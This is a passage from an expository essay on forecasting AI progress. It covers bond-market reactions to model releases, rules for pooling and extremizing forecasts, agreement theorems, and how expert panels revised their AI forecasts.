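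This suggests a rival explanation for weak reactions. When investors disagree, a buyer can easily find a seller after a surprise, so the price doesn't have to move far. Macrosynergy, which writes for investors, adds that traders who follow different forecasters will have placed different bets before the release, so a surprise is less likely to prove them all wrong.

Different interpretations don't necessarily weaken the market's reaction, however. Suppose two equally large groups of investors see the same surprise, and one thinks it makes an asset worth $6 more while the other thinks $2 more. The price rises by about $4, as it would if everyone thought the asset was worth $4 more, and the only difference is that the first group buys from the second.

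In the simplified version of Kandel and Pearson's model that Bollerslev and colleagues use, two groups disagree about how far the published figure overstates the truth. The equations imply that more disagreement of this kind increases trading but doesn't change how far the price moves for each extra point of surprise. Disagreement would weaken the price reaction only under a further assumption, such as that investors have limited willingness to bet against one another.

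Hördahl and colleagues give two reasons for preferring an explanation based on information. First, trading between people with different views doesn't explain why uncertainty about interest rates strengthens the reaction, since cautious investors should take smaller positions when they are less sure. Second, their model predicts that disagreement matters most for the figures that reveal most about future interest rates. That fits the change after the pandemic, when the effect faded for payrolls and grew for consumer prices.

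Badidi rejects the trading explanation for a different reason, citing models in which different interpretations make prices more uncertain and so lead to larger reactions, the opposite of what the data show. The trading explanation also doesn't explain why the effect of disagreement reverses when the panel is experienced.

These replies show that trading can't explain all the results, but it could explain part of the weakening. A poor consensus could too, because it makes reactions to the measured surprise look weaker than they are. The price data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

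Observers who rely on a panel's average AI forecast can miss how forecasters responded to a new result. If half the panel raises its probability of a milestone by 10 percentage points after the result and the other half lowers it by 10, the average doesn't move, although everyone found the result informative. Comparing each person's forecast before and after the result would reveal these changes.

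### What carries over to AI results

The payroll calculation is the market result that applies most directly to AI evaluations. Forecasts of AI progress are likely to diverge when the field is changing quickly, which is also when an observer has most reason to be uncertain. An observer who makes a smaller update because forecasters disagree, without also increasing it to allow for that uncertainty, would account for only one of the two effects seen in the markets.

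Badidi's results suggest looking closely at a panel whose forecasters agree. A new benchmark has no veteran forecasters in her sense, because nobody has predicted its scores every month for a year. Close agreement about its scores deserves more trust if the forecasters reached their estimates separately and either have good records on similar tests or have tried the new models themselves.

The change in the payroll data is a reason not to apply one fixed discount to a benchmark throughout its life. An observer who had worked out in 2024 how much weight to give SWE-bench Verified scores would have needed to reassess that weight by early 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting them.

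The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI evaluations. Economists can estimate it for payrolls because the figure comes out every month in nearly the same form. Born and colleagues had 197 payroll releases, and they estimated the effect of disagreement at −0.082 with a standard error of 0.018. With ten releases of the same quality, the standard error would have been about 0.08, as large as the effect. It would take about 38 releases, or more than three years of monthly data, for the effect to be twice its standard error, and few AI benchmarks last that long.

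AI results also have no fixed release calendar, so people forecasting them usually have no due date to prompt a late revision. Bloomberg's forecasters know when each economic figure is due, and Badidi found that about 85% of their forecasts dated from the last five days before the release. When a company publishes a benchmark score along with a new model and its price, analysts can't attribute even a market reaction within minutes to the score.

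A statistical agency publishes the payroll figure on schedule, whether it is good or bad, so investors can treat most errors in it as equally likely to go either way. Their reactions to it therefore offer little guidance on how far to discount scores that an AI developer has chosen to announce. A company's silence about a benchmark it used to report can also be informative.

Even where the comparison is close, market behaviour only shows what investors do, and they may be wrong. If they underreacted to surprises when forecasts were scattered, prices should keep moving in the same direction over the following days. Badidi found no sign of this over the next one to five days. That counts against investors simply being slow, but several days of other news could easily hide a small error, and the test wouldn't detect one that takes investors longer than a week to correct.

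Investors also have a different goal from most observers of AI. They want to know what an asset is worth, so they can reasonably ignore a figure that reveals a great deal about the economy if its effects on profits and interest rates offset each other. Someone who wants to know how capable a model is should still update on an equally informative evaluation result, even if its effects on an asset's value offset each other.

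## How markets respond to AI model releases

New AI models have no fixed release schedule or consensus forecast, but economists have studied how bond prices moved around their release dates. Long-term US government bond yields tended to fall when leading companies released new models. Economists have several explanations for this, some of which imply opposite things about what investors expect from AI.

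### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for signs that investors expect AI to change living standards dramatically. Their July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They focused on bonds because a Treasury's payments are fixed, so its price mainly reflects how much investors value money received in the future. A share price also depends on the company's future profits.

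Average Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on TIPS (Treasuries whose payments rise with inflation) also fell.

These event studies cover 15 or 30 trading days on either side of a release, a far wider window than studies of economic data use. A lot of other news arrives in that time. To test whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of false release dates, matching the real number of releases in each year, and checked how often they produced changes as extreme. With the 15-day window and a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of such a result was 3.9%. With the 30-day window it was 13.2%, which is too high to rule out chance.

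This test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which would be wrong if one company's release leads its rivals to release sooner. A second test therefore kept the real dates and shifted the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It gave weaker results, with probabilities of 8% and 15%. The estimated change in yields was still negative when the researchers controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

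It is puzzling that yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders do see models early (METR had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public), but two or three weeks is a long lead. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved no more than usual. Share prices vary enough over six weeks to hide a real reaction, but it is still odd that government bonds show clearer evidence of AI news than shares in Nvidia, whose chips several AI companies use.

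### Sorting releases into good and bad news

A new model can be better or worse than people expected, so Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus to sort the releases. Forecasters on the site predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge benchmarks. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news about the pace of AI if the median date moved earlier between 15 trading days before the release and 15 after it, and as bad news if it moved later.

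The table shows the probability, corrected for testing many bonds, of yield changes at least as extreme as those observed if releases had no effect.

| Releases | False dates, 15-day window | False dates, 30-day window | Shifted yields, 15-day window | Shifted yields, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 with good news | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with bad news | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

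Andrews and Farboodi plot the yield changes for the two groups but don't state an average for either. The plots show large declines around good news. The declines around bad news are smaller and indistinguishable from chance.

A clear result in one group and an unclear result in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when the second is smaller. The researchers therefore also ranked the releases by the change in the Metaculus date and by the change in yields. Over the 15-day window, the rankings had a correlation of 0.50 for 10-year Treasuries and 0.61 for 10-year TIPS, so yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by a larger amount. When yields were measured over the 30-day window, the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22, which could easily be chance.

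Yields didn't rise after bad news, as might be expected if good news lowers them. The "bad" releases may not have been bad news. Metaculus also asks whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, and the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

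### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The simplest theory predicts the opposite. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In the version that Andrews and Farboodi use:

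long-term real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of an extreme outcome − allowance for uncertainty

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. An extreme outcome is one after which bonds no longer matter, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution. In the model, this effect grows with a bond's maturity, so a rise in uncertainty should lower rates on the longest-term bonds the most. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of this pattern, which leaves growth and extreme outcomes as the remaining explanations.

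Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered the relevant rate by about 0.098 percentage points. If γ is 2, investors must have cut their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points, or their annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these cuts total 1.47 and 2.93 points. In an economy growing about 2% a year, a 1.47-point cut would mean that investors no longer expected most of that growth, even though AI was improving rapidly. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the figures seem surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

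The people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets. Everyone else may expect lower incomes and save more, which pushes down the yield on safe bonds.

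Rich people's savings could have a similar effect. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI moves income to capital owners, who save more as they get richer. The long-run interest rate is ρ/(1 + θW), where W is their wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4%, a rise in θW from 1/3 to 1 lowers the rate from 3% to 2%. But in the July 2026 version of the model, interest rates rise during the investment boom and fall only later. That fits the bond data poorly, because TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around good-news releases.

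Another possibility is that AI improves the government's finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, starts from official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth should therefore leave more money to repay bondholders. By the paper's calculation, an extra 0.1 points of growth raises the value of the government's $32 trillion debt by $1.3 trillion, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. If this were the main explanation, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price mostly followed its usual path.

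The bond investor PIMCO estimates that about half of the decline in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. This suggests that investors both expected lower short-term interest rates and wanted long-term Treasuries more, though it doesn't show why demand for Treasuries rose.

AI can also push yields up. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt by early June, and that analysts partly blamed AI investment for a rise in 30-year yields to their highest level since 2007. Yields can still fall around model releases even if AI borrowing raises them over the year.

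### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's original sample were closed, meaning companies kept control of them. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open models, released between November 2022 and August 2025.

The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 17.6 basis points around closed model releases and rose by 12.8 around open ones, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. The difference of about 30 basis points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise around open models is less certain on its own, and in several of Björkegren's checks it was hard to distinguish from the normal trend. The average effect across both kinds of release was close to zero.

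The Metaculus date for general AI moved similarly around releases of open and closed models, so yields probably didn't differ because forecasters learned different things about the pace of AI. Open models tend to be less advanced and more often come from Chinese companies, but yields didn't differ consistently by a model's performance, its distance from the best model or, among open models, its country of origin. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the two kinds of model to benefit different people. Open models may also encourage more companies to borrow money and build their own systems, which would raise interest rates. Or the release dates may happen to coincide with other market movements.

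Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. This weakens the case for using Metaculus to sort releases, but his main comparison mixes open and closed models, whose opposite effects could cancel out. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around good news, but the evidence was weaker.

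### A clear reaction with an unclear meaning

In September 2025, the economics blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" to the question in Andrews and Farboodi's title, which is whether markets believe in transformative AI. The abstract it quoted said that falling yields implied lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes. By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had studied more releases and considered several rival explanations. They still found that yields fell, but concluded that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously.

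Suppose an observer starts with a 50% probability that a release made investors more optimistic about growth. On the simple theory, yields might have a 20% chance of falling if investors became more optimistic and an 80% chance if they didn't. A fall in yields then lowers the observer's probability to 20%. If Maresca or Lustig and his co-authors are right, the chances might instead be 70% and 30%, and the same fall raises the probability to 70%. An observer who trusts both theories equally would average the chances to 45% and 55%, and so would move only from 50% to 45%.

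The Metaculus median can hide disagreement about a release even when it moves. Suppose five forecasters expect general AI in 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2050. After a release, they say 2027, 2028, 2032, 2045 and 2060. The median has moved from 2033 to 2032, suggesting that general AI will arrive sooner, but two of the five forecasters now expect it later, and the range of forecasts has grown from 22 years to 33.

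Andrews and Farboodi partly checked for this by sorting the releases again by the 25th or 75th percentile of the Metaculus forecast. In the example, the 25th percentile moves two years earlier and the 75th moves five years later, so the two sorts would put the release in different groups. Their results were similar with either percentile, which suggests such splits don't drive the main finding. But the percentiles combine each forecaster's uncertainty with disagreement between forecasters, so they can't show how often a release divided the forecasters.

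### Testing whether disagreement changes the reaction

None of these studies tests whether markets react differently when forecasters disagreed before a release. The closest evidence is about trading, which can rise when investors interpret news differently. Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic change in Treasury trading around good or bad news. But Treasury trading is so heavy that a small increase caused by AI news could easily go undetected.

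A proper test would need each forecaster's prediction of a model's score on named benchmarks, collected shortly before the release. Forecasters would also have to give a range for each prediction, so that their uncertainty could be measured separately from their disagreement, because the two had opposite effects on reactions to economic data. Asking the same people again after the release would show whether it increased their disagreement. The Metaculus question can't replace these forecasts, since it concerns a distant date and different people may answer it before and after a release.

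Even with those forecasts, 30 releases would probably be too few. Detecting the effect of disagreement would take about 38 releases for payrolls, and observations of AI releases are much less precise. If price changes in successive periods are independent, ordinary market noise grows with the square root of the window's length. Over 30 trading days of six and a half hours each, it would be about 34 times as large as over the ten minutes that Born and colleagues used. Economists would also have to estimate reactions to open and closed models separately, which would leave even fewer releases in each group.

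Shorter windows would help most, but they require news that arrives at a known moment. An independent tester could announce when it will publish a score, and economists could then compare prices a few minutes before and after. A prediction market on when AI will reach a specific milestone would be easier to interpret than a Treasury yield, because a rise in the price of "by 2030" means traders think the milestone is more likely to be reached by then. Such markets can still react early. Björkegren notes that traders betting on the release week of GPT-5 began to move towards the right answer four days before its release.

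## Combining the forecasts again after the result

After a new score comes out, the members of a panel revise their forecasts, and an observer who relied on the panel's average needs a new forecast. The observer can average the revised forecasts or update the old average using the new score. With ordinary averaging, these two methods give different answers.

### Averaging first or updating first

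Statisticians call a rule for combining forecasts a pool. The linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities, though some forecasters may count for more than others:

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where the weights w add up to 1

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, and an optimist thinks there is a 60% chance. A model then gets a high score on an evaluation. Both forecasters think the chance of such a score was 60% if AI will automate AI research by 2030 and 20% if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The sceptic moves to 25% and the optimist to 82%, which average to 53%. But applying the same ratio to the average of their old forecasts, 35%, gives 62%.

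The difference comes from the weights. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool for cases where the observer thinks one forecaster is right but doesn't know which. In that case, the score is also evidence about whom to believe. The sceptic's overall chance of a high score was 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 24%. The optimist's was 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 44%. Each forecaster's weight should change in proportion:

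new weight = old weight × probability the forecaster gave to the result, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

The sceptic's weight falls from 50% to 24/68, or 35%, and the optimist's rises to 65%. The weighted average of 25% and 82% is then 62%, the same figure as updating the old average gives.

Of 100 imaginary futures drawn from the sceptic's view, 24 have the high score, and the claim is true in 6 of those. Of 100 drawn from the optimist's view, 44 have the high score, and the claim is true in 36 of those. The claim is therefore true in 42 of the 68 futures with a high score, or 62%. Averaging the updated forecasts equally instead gives the sceptic's 24 futures the same total weight as the optimist's 44.

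Updating the old average already reweights the forecasters, so an observer who has done that shouldn't reweight them again. Calculating the weights separately is still useful because the observer may want to apply them to the panel's other forecasts. That makes sense only if the forecaster who is right about this question is also likely to be right about the others.

### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead of probabilities. With equal weights, the combined odds are the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, which for two forecasters is the square root of their product. The sceptic's odds of 1 to 9 and the optimist's odds of 3 to 2 combine to about 0.41, or a probability of 29%. After the result, their odds are 1 to 3 and 9 to 2, which combine to 1.22, or 55%. Updating the original combined forecast of 29% by the likelihood ratio of 3 also gives 55%.

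| Pool | Before the result | Forecasters update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 35% | 53% | 62% |
| Linear, reweighted by the result | 35% | 62% | 62% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 29% | 55% | 55% |

Averaging the log-odds before or after the update gives the same result if the weights add up to 1, because a shared likelihood ratio of 3 adds log 3 to each forecaster's log-odds and therefore to the average. The gap between the forecasters also stays the same in log-odds, although it grows from 50 to 57 percentage points.

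Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, because from the outside the panel behaves like one person following Bayes' rule. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, trace the name to Albert Madansky's work in 1964. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool has the property. The reweighted linear pool doesn't contradict the theorem, since it uses the probability each forecaster gave to the result as well as their forecast of the claim.

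Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give a practical argument for external Bayesianity, which is that without it, someone who controls when information comes out can change the group's conclusion. If a panel's organisers publish a linear average and update it themselves between surveys, a company could make the published figure 62% by releasing its score just after a survey, or 53% by releasing it just before.

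External Bayesianity also has a drawback, because the logarithmic pool still gives the sceptic and the optimist equal weight after the result, even though the optimist had thought the score nearly twice as likely. Applying the new weights of 35% and 65% to the log-odds would give a combined forecast of 64%, but it would then matter again whether the forecasts were combined before or after updating. External Bayesianity is therefore a good requirement when a result is evidence about AI but not about the forecasters. That is hard to believe when the forecasters hold rival theories of AI progress.

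The property also requires forecasters to agree on the likelihood ratio. When they don't, pooling their updated log-odds amounts to using the geometric mean of their ratios. The optimist's ratio of 4 and the sceptic's ratio of 1.1 in the earlier table have a geometric mean of 2.1, while averaging the probabilities they gave the score produces a ratio of 1.7.

### When the choice of pool matters

The two pools differ by only a few points for forecasts of 10% and 60%, but the difference becomes large when someone gives a very low probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, which have a logarithmic pool of about 3%. Their linear pool is 25%. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the final median forecasts of catastrophe were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants. If we treat these as two people's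 forecasts, the linear pool is 10% and the logarithmic pool is 1.7%.

People who prefer the logarithmic pool point out that the linear pool hardly responds to extreme forecasts. The average of 10% and 0.1% is almost the same as the average of 10% and one in a trillion. If the second forecaster has good reasons, the linear pool seems to discard a lot of information. *Average probabilities, not log odds* answers that one forecaster, even an unreliable one, can move an average of log-odds by any amount but can't move an average of many probabilities very far.

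Readers of that post gave good examples on both sides. In one, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says one in ten, so the linear pool gives about 1%, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. In another, nine people guess that someone is very unlikely to catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence, but the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every variant of the virus that causes Covid. The numbers are the same in both cases, so an observer needs to know how the tenth person got their answer to decide whether to trust the nine or the tenth.

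Another reader simulated forecasters who follow the same story but stop at different times. The logarithmic pool did better because the forecasters who followed it longer knew more and tended to give more extreme probabilities. Panels forecasting AI resemble this when some members have followed the latest releases and others haven't, but less so when a forecaster gives extreme probabilities because of a strong theory.

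The logarithmic pool also has trouble with questions that have more than two answers. Suppose three experts forecast whether AI will first pass some test in 2027, in 2028, or after 2028. Each gives 50% to a different answer and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds for each answer separately gives 32.5% three times, which adds up to about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but the probability of 2027 then depends on how the organisers divided the alternatives. It is 32.5% if they ask only "2027 or not?" and 33.3% if they list all three answers.

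The linear pool gives 33.3% either way. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can have both this consistency and external Bayesianity unless it copies one forecaster. The paper also notes that some statisticians reject both tests, because a pooled forecast is nobody's actual belief and needn't behave like one. An observer can therefore reasonably choose the pool that suits the panel. A linear pool with reweighting suits forecasters who hold rival theories, and a logarithmic pool suits those who share a general approach but differ in how strong they find the evidence. If the two pools give results as far apart as 10% and 1.7%, publishing both is more honest than choosing one.

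### Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%

An average of good forecasts is often too cautious. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives random error as one reason. If the best possible estimate is 99%, random error can make a forecast less than one point too high but many points too low, so such errors pull the average towards 50%. Taking the median or averaging log-odds largely avoids this.

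The other reason, which affects every pool, is that forecasters who know they lack some of the available evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%. If many people each forecast 60% based on different evidence, someone who had seen all of it could be far more confident than any of them.

Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor a greater than 1:

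extremized odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

Extremizing with a factor of 2.5 turns a pooled forecast of 70% into 89%. Baron and colleagues tested extremizing on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. The best factor for the average forecast was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as more expert on the question, and 3.08 among the rest, who presumably knew they were missing more information. Extremizing reduced the more expert group's Brier score, which measures squared error, from 0.187 to 0.148. The researchers chose the factors after seeing the outcomes, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

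How far to extremize depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it land heads. Each should give a two-thirds chance that the coin is two-headed. The combined forecast should stay at two-thirds if they saw the same flip, but rise to four-fifths if they saw different flips. The individual forecasts are the same either way, so an observer can't combine them correctly without knowing whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

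*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* applies this to teams of forecasters. An average of forecasts needs little extremizing when the forecasters work closely together, and a lot when the forecasts come from very different sources. AI forecasters who all extend the same trend line are closer to the team that works together.

All the forecasters have seen a public evaluation result, so extremizing their combined forecast afterwards counts the result more than once. Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 moves the sceptic and optimist's logarithmic pool from 29% to 10% before the result and from 55% to 62% after it. Moving from 10% to 62% takes a likelihood ratio of about 15.6, which is the result's actual ratio of 3 raised to the power of 2.5, so the observer has treated one score as two and a half independent scores.

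The remedy is to extremize the old forecasts, which may rest on separate evidence, and then update on the result once. This gives 24% rather than 62%. If the sceptic and optimist had relied on the same evidence from the start, the observer shouldn't extremize, and the answer would be the ordinary 55%.

Extremizing also assumes that the forecasters started near 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who start at 10% and each find independent evidence that takes them to 25%. Each expert's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, so their combined forecast should be 50%. Extremizing their average of 25% by a factor of 2.5 would lower it to 6%. If forecasters began with a low probability that AI would automate research by some date, a forecast below 50% can still mean that each of them has found evidence in favour.

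When the shared starting point is known and the evidence is independent, the observer doesn't need to guess a factor. The observer can divide each forecaster's odds by the starting odds to recover that person's evidence, then multiply the starting odds by all the ratios. Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling. It also explains why the pooled forecast should be above 90% when every panelist says 90% based on independent private evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the logarithmic pool, by contrast, as giving the forecast of a hypothetical expert with average evidence.

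### Weighting forecasters by their record

The rule that cut the sceptic's weight from 50% to 35% can be applied again each time a question resolves. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the general version for statistical models, in which each model's weight is the probability that it is the best one, given how well it has forecast so far. The weights can change quickly. After ten independent results like the first, to which the optimist gave 44% and the sceptic 24%, the optimist would have 99.8% of the weight.

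AI results are rarely that independent. If one unusually strong model sets ten records in the same month, all ten scores may reflect the same surprise. Counting them as two results would give the optimist 77% of the weight. Nobody knows the right number, but ten is clearly too high for scores this closely related.

A few questions are weak evidence of skill, even if they are independent. Suppose a good forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a series of events that happen 70% of the time, while a worse one gives 60%. After ten questions, the worse forecaster would be ahead about 35% of the time. On average, it would take about 107 questions for the record to favour the better forecaster by 10 to 1. The AI Digest survey covered only a handful of benchmarks, so an observer who gave most of the weight to its most accurate respondents would largely be rewarding luck.

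A forecaster's track record may also measure the wrong skill, because someone can predict next year's scores very well and still have a poor understanding of what they mean. In that survey, people who expected advanced AI early and those who expected it late differed little in how accurately they forecast the 2025 results.

An observer with only a short record of the forecasters' past accuracy can start from equal weights and move them part of the way toward the weights calculated from that record. For example, if the calculated weights are 80% and 20%, using 65% and 35% would keep half of the change. A record should count for more when it covers many questions that are unrelated to each other but close to the target question, such as whether AI systems have completed real research projects.

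### Learning from other people's revisions

An observer can also learn from how other people react to a score, but may easily count the score more than once. Suppose an observer starts at 20%, applies a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 43%. Five colleagues then announce that they have tripled their own odds. If the observer treats each announcement as new evidence with a ratio of 3, the probability rises to 99.5%, even though there has been only one score. As Dietrich notes in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, several people observing exactly the same information is no better than one person observing it.

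An observer can make the same mistake with a panel's average. The sceptic and optimist's new logarithmic pool of 55% already includes the result, so applying the likelihood ratio of 3 to it counts the result twice and gives 79%. Panels in which only some members have responded to the result are harder to use. If the sceptic has moved to 25% but the optimist's 60% dates from before the result, the logarithmic pool is 41%, which includes only half of the update. The observer should first update the optimist's forecast to 82%, then pool.

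To find out what a colleague's revision adds, the observer can divide the colleague's odds after the result by their odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio the colleague used. A colleague who goes from 30% to 56% has used a ratio of about 3. If the observer used the same ratio, the revision adds nothing. A colleague who goes from 30% to 72% has used a ratio of 6, and an observer who used 3 needs to know where the extra factor of 2 came from. If the colleague has tried the model and seen something that the score doesn't show, the observer should count that too and move from 43% to 60%. If the colleague just thinks the benchmark is a better guide than the observer does, they have read the same evidence differently, and the observer should weigh the two readings against each other. If the colleague moved further because everyone else had, the extra factor adds no new evidence.

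Forecasts alone don't distinguish these cases. Panel organisers could help by collecting revised forecasts before showing members what others said, and by asking each member what they relied on besides the published score.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior, update by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. This seems to imply that honest forecasters shouldn't still disagree after comparing forecasts, but common knowledge is a strong condition. Each person has to know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example where two people know each other's probabilities and still differ, because one doesn't know that the other knows.

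People can reach this state by talking. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if two such people keep announcing their updated probabilities, they agree after a finite number of rounds. In the coin example, suppose the forecasters know that they saw different flips. If one saw heads and the other saw tails, the first announces two-thirds and the second announces zero, since a two-headed coin can't land tails. The first then moves to zero too. If both saw heads, each announces two-thirds, infers that the other also saw heads, and moves to four-fifths. They end up above both original forecasts because each has learned about a second flip. If they had known that they saw the same flip land heads, both would have stayed at two-thirds.

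The theorem therefore doesn't imply that people should split the difference, and they can agree without having used everything they know. Suppose two people each see the result of a separate fair coin flip and have to give the probability that the coins match. Both say 50% whatever they see, and repeating it teaches them nothing, though they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. This is a good reason for an AI panel to exchange evidence as well as probabilities. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) cites recent work on when agreement does amount to sharing all the information.

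*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that even a slightly weaker form of common knowledge rules out substantial differences between the probabilities of forecasters who share a prior. It also covers forecasters who know each other's probabilities only approximately. For example, if it is common knowledge that one person's probability is between 5% and 20% and the other's is between 30% and 60%, they can't both be reasoning from the same prior.

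Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of a shared prior. *The Complexity of Agreement* defends it by arguing that if two people's priors differ because of their experiences, those "priors" are really posteriors from an earlier common starting point. The two people could in principle compare those experiences, but a forecaster can't list everything that shaped their sense of how fast technology usually develops. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk barely brought its two sides closer, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed badly there.

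If a well-informed colleague still disagrees with an observer after they have compared evidence, the observer should look for the condition for agreement that wasn't met. If one of them forgot to mention some evidence, that evidence is a reason to update. If only their starting assumptions differ, the colleague's forecast adds no information about the score, but the observer may still have reason to doubt their own assumptions, especially if the colleague's have predicted earlier results better.

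## How forecasters have updated, and how to check an update

Later forecasts and outcomes can show whether people changed their minds by the right amount. Three AI panels have published some of this evidence, and economists have two tests for whether forecasters update too much or too little.

### LEAP's panellists after nine months

In summer 2025, LEAP asked its panellists how much AI would affect society by 2040. They gave a probability to each of the ten levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which was devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

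| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

Most people changed their forecasts only a little. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. If those percentages describe the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people made large upward changes and about 29 made large downward ones. If large changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time. The smaller changes were more clearly upward. The share of experts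 who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, and level 8 replaced level 7 as the superforecasters' most common choice.

Some of the movement is probably noise, because few people give the same answer twice. If each answer varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.63 levels, 26% of panellists would move by more than a level even if nobody had learned anything. But random variation would produce as many falls as rises, so the rise in the average is better evidence of real updating than the number of people who moved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real updating from noise. The institute could measure the noise directly by asking some panellists the same question again a week later.

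Nobody can yet say whether the panellists moved far enough, since the question is about 2040.

### Forecasts made in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

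| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
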